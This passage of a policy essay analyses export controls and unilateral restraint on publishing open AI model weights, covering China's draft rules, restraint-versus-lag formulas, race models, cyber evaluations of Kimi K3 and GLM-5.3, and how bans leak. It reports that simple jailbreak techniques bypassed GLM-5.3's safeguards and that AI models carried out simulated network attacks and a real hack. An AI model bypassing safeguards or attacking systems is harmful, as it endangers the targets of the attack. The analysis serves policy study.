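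Protecting trade secrets explains more of the list. Cui Fan, the professor who commented on TikTok in 2020, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Analysts quoted by the state newspaper spoke openly of preventing the outflow of core technologies. The proposed entries on solar cells, chip design and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips fit this aim well, as does the duty to register a foreign takeover. Open-weight releases do not fit it, because a company that publishes its weights gives away the product, although it usually keeps the training data and much of the method.

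The draft could also be a bargaining tool. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), linked it to the rivalry with Washington. In September the two governments had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China has used export controls this way before. In October 2025 it tightened its rules on rare-earth metals, then suspended them the next month as part of a truce with Trump. The ministry says that the new entries are routine and do not target any country. But Xinhua reports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, would get extra help with exports needed for joint work. That is hard to reconcile with Yuyuan Tantian's claim that the United States sorts countries into camps while China uses neutral technical criteria.

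However, a control on weights is a limited threat against Washington, because China cannot withdraw the models that foreign companies already run, and withholding future ones would send those customers to American competitors. There is no public evidence that Beijing has offered to drop the draft in exchange for anything.

In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues instead that Beijing is letting open models flow while making clear that it could stop them. The draft's details support this reading better than the other explanations. Officials would have a definition of the leading models, a legal requirement to apply before each release, and a provision making open-sourcing easier that they could withdraw without creating a new system. Exporting without a licence can also be a crime under the technology export law. In August 2020, a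 new export-control entry took effect two weeks after Trump's order.

The same text could, however, result from an unplanned compromise. The July reports described officials who wanted to limit foreign downloads and companies that objected. A licence that everyone receives gives both sides something. Only a delay or refusal of a licence for an open release would distinguish the two explanations, and the ministry cannot delay or refuse one until it adopts the catalogue.

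### Why Beijing has tolerated open releases

The ministries have allowed every major open release so far. Webster argues that the benefits have been considerable. Open models showed that China was not as far behind as people had thought, and put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. They may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and they help start-ups attract money and staff. They also put pressure on American developers' high prices. American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories short of computing power, so it helps them when other people run the models on their own machines.

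Webster doubts the popular theory that the Communist Party will eventually ban open models because dissidents could use them. Fine-tuning could remove the political constraints trained into a model, but to reach large numbers of people in China, a dissident would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take hardware worth millions of dollars, which is hard to hide.

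Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber attacks on Chinese interests will lead China to adopt controls, though evidently they had not by August. A joint American and British government assessment had rated recent Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber abilities, which could explain why officials were relaxed about Kimi K3. The assessment is harder to reconcile with RANE's description of GLM-5.2 unless, as may well be the case, finding flaws is much easier than carrying out a whole attack. The October draft at least suggests that officials had begun to take the cyber risk seriously, since malware is the ministry's first example of what it wanted to control.

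In its own justification for openness, Yuyuan Tantian says that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open weights allow universities, small companies and governments everywhere to find problems and build defences. It is right that testing takes fewer chips, but outside researchers who find a dangerous ability in published weights can only warn people about it. Officials could still act on the results if they ran such tests in the days between registration and release, but the announcement doesn't require companies to leave them that time.

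## Whether one state's restraint is credible while others compete

A government's limit on its own companies is credible if the companies and foreign rivals believe it will hold once keeping it hurts the country's interests. A company that expects officials to give in keeps preparing to release its model and lobbies against the limit. A foreign laboratory that expects the same has less reason to hold back its own model.

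Companies have some reason to doubt that a state will keep its restrictions while others compete. The United States dropped most of its encryption controls soon after a survey counted 805 foreign encryption products. The Commerce Department gave up the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. Governor Newsom vetoed California's ban on dangerous releases, and New York's legislature removed its own ban before it took effect. All of these retreats followed pressure from industry.

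### What a lead is worth

Holding back a model does the most good while nobody else has published an equally capable one. Let h be the harm a country avoids each month while people cannot download such a model, T the number of months until someone else releases an equivalent, and G the gain the country gives up in sales, influence and useful work. Restraint pays if

h × T > G

Take the Californian company whose model helps amateurs break into hospitals. Suppose that publishing the weights would cause $300 million of damage a month, and that withholding them would cost the country $1.5 billion. I have to invent these figures because nobody has measured either quantity, but they show how much depends on the lead:

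| Lead over the next release (T) | Harm avoided (h × T) | Gain forgone (G) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| 12 months | $3.6 billion | $1.5 billion | +$2.1 billion |

The break-even lead is 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 months.

The formula treats G as a one-off loss, such as customers lost permanently to a foreign model. If the whole loss built up month by month, T would cancel out, and restraint would be worthwhile whenever the monthly harm exceeded the monthly loss. Real losses are probably a mixture of the two.

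The break-even lead also depends on whose harm the government counts. Hackers with an American model would attack hospitals everywhere, while most of the lost sales would be American. If a quarter of the damage fell on the United States and officials ignored the rest, h would drop to $75 million and the break-even lead would rise to 20 months. A government that considers only its own country's interest will therefore restrain its companies too rarely.

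Restraint can still have benefits that the formula leaves out. Foreign laboratories study published weights and build on them, so they may take longer to match a model that is withheld. Defenders can also use the time before an equivalent model is public to repair their systems, which prevents some attacks even after its release.

Once a foreign company publishes an equivalent model, a government gains little by continuing to hold its own company back. It will predictably come under pressure to lift the limit, so a promise to hold out is hard to believe. A limit that expires when an equivalent model is public is easier to believe. The Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights worked somewhat like this, but DeepSeek's R1 exposed the difficulty of having officials decide what counts as equivalent.

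### Sinking costs and tying hands

In a 1997 article on signalling in foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a threat believable. It can sink costs, taking a loss now that it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands, arranging to suffer a loss later if it backs down. A public threat does this if voters punish leaders who retreat.

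Sunk costs show that a government cares, but they don't affect what it does later, because the money is gone either way. Tying hands does affect later behavior, because it leaves leaders worse off if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but the risk of war is greater because backing down would hurt them.

A government could sink costs by building a large testing centre or compensating a company for delaying the release of model weights. It could tie its hands with a treaty or a statute that only the legislature can change. If backing down carries a penalty P, the government backs down only when the benefit exceeds P.

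Governments would face little penalty for abandoning most of the limits in force in 2026. The American testing framework is voluntary and unpublished, so outsiders would struggle to notice if officials abandoned it, let alone punish them. Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic by letter and lifted it the same way 18 days later. The Chinese draft would give open releases an automatic licence, which would commit the ministries to nothing. The EU's AI Act is harder to abandon, because changing it takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states.

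Fearon argues that binding commitments can raise the risk of war. The milder risk here is that a law stays in force after it has stopped being useful. Under US export controls, American companies shipped 40-bit encryption abroad for years while foreigners could buy stronger products elsewhere. An expiry clause reduces that risk, but it also makes it easier for the government to abandon its restraint.

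### Racing with a small lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

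A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The follower will cut corners whenever

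s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > Δ ÷ e

so the most caution the leader can afford is Δ ÷ e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.4, or a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the lead cuts the affordable caution to 0.2. Halving the enmity instead raises it to 0.8.

The model fits a race to build a decisive technology better than it fits the publication of weights, because many companies can publish similar AI models without anyone winning outright. But it supports the idea that a leader's restraint depends on its lead. In the model, hostility between rivals also uses up that lead faster. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, and public benchmarks and leaderboards give AI companies this information.

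### How far behind the others are

The lag between open and closed models is the best available guide to T, and several groups have estimated it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and checks how long ago closed models reached the score that the best open models have now. Epoch researcher Barry did the same for cyber abilities alone in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

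*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests by the British AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some a data analyst might manage to others that need deep expertise. It also ran longer simulated attacks on computer networks.

| What the estimate compares | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
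| Open and closed models overall, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber abilities of open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber abilities of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
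| Chinese and American models overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

The cyber estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI found a narrowing gap, but the closed models it matched to GLM-5.2 dated from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI did not try to predict whether open models would repeat them. The longer lag for GLM-5.3 probably reflects those jumps. The estimates also compare released models, while companies often have stronger ones in testing. Uren notes that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

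With the invented figures above, a four-month lead would fall short of the break-even point and a seven-month lead would pass it. The evidence on lags therefore does not show whether restraint is worthwhile. That depends on the size of the harm, which is much harder to measure.

T also differs greatly between countries. If the American government stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from publishing its best weights, an equivalent open model might follow four to seven months later. If it stopped an American developer whose open models trail the Chinese ones, the ban would gain no time, because a better model would already be online. The leading developers of open models, Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all answer to the same Chinese ministries, so a Chinese limit would cover them all and T would last until a developer elsewhere caught up. China is therefore better placed than the United States to make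 unilateral restraint on open weights work, at least for now.

### What Kimi K3 could do

Governments can sometimes examine a model before its weights go online. UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, while Kimi K3 was available only through hosted access.

The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for the stages it reaches. K3 scored 32 percent and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

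The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six and seven of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies would be harder targets. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

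The evidence changed about three weeks after K3's results had reassured some officials. Moonshot published the model's weights, under a custom licence according to TechInformed, and on 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws, scoring 84.5 percent against 83.8 on another benchmark. It was still much slower at building attacks, completing 130 tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247.

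The best open model's ExploitBench score more than doubled between June and August. The two sets of tests may not be strictly comparable, but the increase is too large to be explained by differences between them. A government that decides after testing one model has to keep testing, and its decision about the last model may already be out of date.

### What companies gain by publishing

G differs between companies as well as countries. A leading American laboratory's weights are its product, so it would publish them only for some special reason. Chinese laboratories have stronger motives to publish. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.AI, said in November 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", according to Uren. Li also mentioned contributing to research. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company may be willing to run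 its model on their own machines.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese companies' open-weight strategy with the way Huawei sold telecom networks. The companies give the weights away, sell products and services around them, and profit as customers come to depend on them. If this is right, a company that delays a release loses more as more customers choose a rival in the meantime, and a Chinese company that paused alone might lose them to another Chinese company.

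Lower prices add to the appeal of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Low prices help small security firms, but they also help criminals who want to attack many targets. The figures somewhat overstate V4-Pro's price advantage, because it got less far in the simulated attack.

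Companies will still accept a short delay. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying a release. In Fearon's terms, Z.AI sank a small cost but did not tie its hands, because it announced the release date along with the delay.

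Z.AI then published the weights under an MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company admitted it could not control how people would use or modify the model after that.

### How a ban leaks

If a government forbids a release or orders platforms to remove a model, people will get around the ban in several ways, and the easiest is to copy the file. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a cheap portable drive. A platform can block exact copies by computing a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, and comparing it with a list of fingerprints of banned files. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so this stops only people who don't bother to alter the file.

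Fine-tuned copies are harder to catch, because fine-tuning can alter every number in the file and the uploader can rename the model. Inspectors could compare the two models' weights statistically or compare their answers, which works reasonably well when somebody suspects a particular model. But platforms would have to do this for every upload, including models merged with others or distilled into smaller ones.

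Older models already online are a further problem. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got most of the new cyber ability from additional training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another laboratory with enough computing power and skill could have continued the training itself. A ban on GLM-5.3 would therefore have withheld only the results of Z.AI's additional training.

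Companies can also move abroad. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, opened a subsidiary in Brisbane and hired two Australian programmers, so that it could sell strong encryption abroad without American export licences. Tech Policy Press warns that broad controls on AI could push developers towards more permissive countries in the same way, and leave officials knowing less about where models go.

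Moving is easier before training than after. Once a model exists in California or Beijing, sending its weights to a foreign office is an export that the government could forbid. China undid Meta's purchase of Manus even though Manus had moved to Singapore. A developer that wants to publish freely therefore has to move its researchers and rent computing power abroad before it has a dangerous model. That is a serious step to avoid a restriction that might never affect it. I have found no AI laboratory that moved mainly to escape a limit on publishing weights, though no government had enforced such a limit by December 2026.

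### Where export controls still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks. They can do so only at the right chokepoints, which are steps that many people depend on and only a few companies control. On this view, chasing copies is hopeless, and officials should look for chokepoints before or around publication.

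The rules of 2026 suggest where those steps might be. Advanced chips are the clearest case, because few companies design or make them, and officials can track physical goods. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), chip controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Similarly, according to an article on Just Security, export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The formula for restraint only requires gaining time, so this is less of an objection to using export controls for safety.

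Unpublished weights are a second candidate, since one company holds the file and knows where every copy is. Controls on private transfers and security rules against theft can both apply to them. The United States no longer has a control-list entry for them, while China's draft would cover even the first public upload of a listed model.

Hosted access is also a chokepoint, though a weaker one for this purpose. Limiting it could slow distillation by foreign laboratories and so lengthen T. But the American government's legal authority to limit it is doubtful, and broad limits would hurt ordinary customers, as the directive to Anthropic did.

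After a model's weights are published, the only remaining way to control its use is through the hardware needed to run the largest models. Hardware controls would work better for Kimi K3 than for GLM-5.3, which is about a ninth the size. These controls would have to rely on cloud companies to notice what their customers run.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, and the next February he extended the decision to toxins.

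The country gave up little by this decision, because its military had nuclear weapons and many planners considered germs unreliable in battle. Advisers also argued that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make cheap weapons of mass destruction. In the formula, G was small, and h included the harm from others learning what Americans had found out.

The announcement helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned the weapons worldwide but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain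 in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the outbreak had a military cause.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme. So a unilateral renunciation can be sincere and legally binding and still fail to convince the rival it is meant to influence. The United States kept to its renunciation even after learning of the cheating, because it did not need the weapons to deter the Soviet Union.

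A Soviet laboratory could hide its work on germ weapons for two decades, but a company publishes model weights openly, and testers can measure the model within days. Other governments would therefore know almost at once if a state broke a promise to restrain its companies. However, they could not reverse the breach, because nobody can collect the copies of a popular model the way a government can destroy a stock of anthrax.

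A state could also cheat less openly by letting someone "steal" the weights and post them on a torrent site, where LLaMA's weights ended up after an unintended leak. The release would be visible, but the government's part in it would be hard to prove.

### The case for holding back alone

The best evidence on unilateral restraint comes from Anthropic, which restrained itself voluntarily. In April 2026 the company gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar abilities reached the public with GLM-5.3, five months after Anthropic's announcement. In the paper's tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but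 did not work against Anthropic's protected models.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and Anthropic would have kept the weights private for commercial reasons anyway. Still, the case shows that a lead of a few months can help if someone uses it. AISI likewise describes the lag as a window for defenders to prepare.

One objection is that finding flaws is faster than fixing them, and a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This was possible because the developers publish fixes in the code before they ship the update. Five months may therefore be enough for a browser company and far too little for a hospital with old equipment. This is a reason to use the lead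 better, and perhaps to lengthen it, but hardly a reason to give it up.

Supporters also point out that believing rivals will never restrain themselves can be self-fulfilling. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI because China will not. Z.AI's delay offers some support for this, since the company borrowed Project Glasswing's structure, including early access for chosen partners. But a two-week delay is weak evidence of imitation, and Z.AI described its plan as a challenge to restricted access as much as a version of it.

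### The case against it

Critics argue that unilateral restraint gives up a large benefit for a short delay. GLM-5.2 came out within days of the American directive that cut off Fable 5 in June. CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the strongest American models, but unlike them, it was freely available.

Restricting model releases also hurts defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse its July break-in, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely, and recommends dropping export controls that miss their aims.

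Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. A ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot, so a tool that both can download helps the gang sooner. That seems right for the first months after a release, but it is less clear over several years, when defenders could build the same tools into the software that hospitals buy. Governments could also give defenders vetted access to closed models, which would have met most of Hugging Face's need if the American companies had been able to recognise a legitimate investigator.

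Another article on Just Security points out that an export control on open models would also do little about misuse at home, because it would restrict only foreigners' access. A domestic law against publishing models that fail a safety test would avoid this problem, though it still wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

The critics' argument is strongest when a company's model is no better than what people can already download, because withholding it gives something up and protects almost nobody. It is weakest for a model well ahead of every open one, where even a few months' delay could matter a great deal. A limit on publishing weights is therefore easier to justify, and to keep, if it applies only to models clearly more dangerous than the best open model available at the time. Such a limit would still have difficulty with gradual improvement, as NTIA's marginal-risk test did, so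 officials would also need a fixed ceiling on risk that rival releases could not raise.

### What parallel rules would change

If the United States and China both limited dangerous releases, T would grow, because the developers most likely to publish an equivalent would be under the same limit. G would shrink, because a company that waited would lose fewer customers to rivals. In the invented example, if parallel rules raised T from 4 months to 12 and cut G from $1.5 billion to $0.5 billion, the net result of restraint would change from a loss of $0.3 billion to a gain of $3.1 billion.

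Parallel release rules would not have to be identical. Each country could still build and use its strongest models, and would promise only not to let its companies release the weights of the most dangerous ones publicly. This is a smaller sacrifice than states made under the Biological Weapons Convention, when they promised to do without a weapon, and it is easier to check.

For mutual restraint to work, the United States and China would both need to test models with their safeguards removed, against roughly the same threshold, some weeks before the weights go online. They could share the tests without sharing the models. China's Announcement No. 48 makes companies register exports but requires no tests. The United States already has testers, but its framework leaves out open models.

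Two countries that agreed to limit releases would each worry that the other would publish first and take the customers. It helps that publication is visible, because a government can answer a breach by lifting its own limit the next day. Suppose that breaking the deal brought a country $1 billion once, and that each new generation of models under the deal was worth $300 million to it. After four generations, or 16 months at three generations a year, the country would have lost more by cheating than it gained.

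Whether 16 months seems short depends on what governments expect of AI. Officials who believe leadership will be decided within a year or two would put little weight on later rounds and be tempted to cheat early. The threat to answer a breach in kind is also awkward, because carrying it out means releasing a second dangerous model. A trade penalty or tighter chip controls would be more sensible, since they hurt the other government without adding to the danger.

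Parallel American and Chinese rules would still not cover developers in other countries. T would last until one of those developers published an equivalent model, and theft of the weights could shorten it at any time. But most of them depend on American or Chinese chips, cloud services or starting models, so the two governments would have considerable influence over them. A few funders had similar influence over the scientists who paused their H5N1 experiments for about a year.
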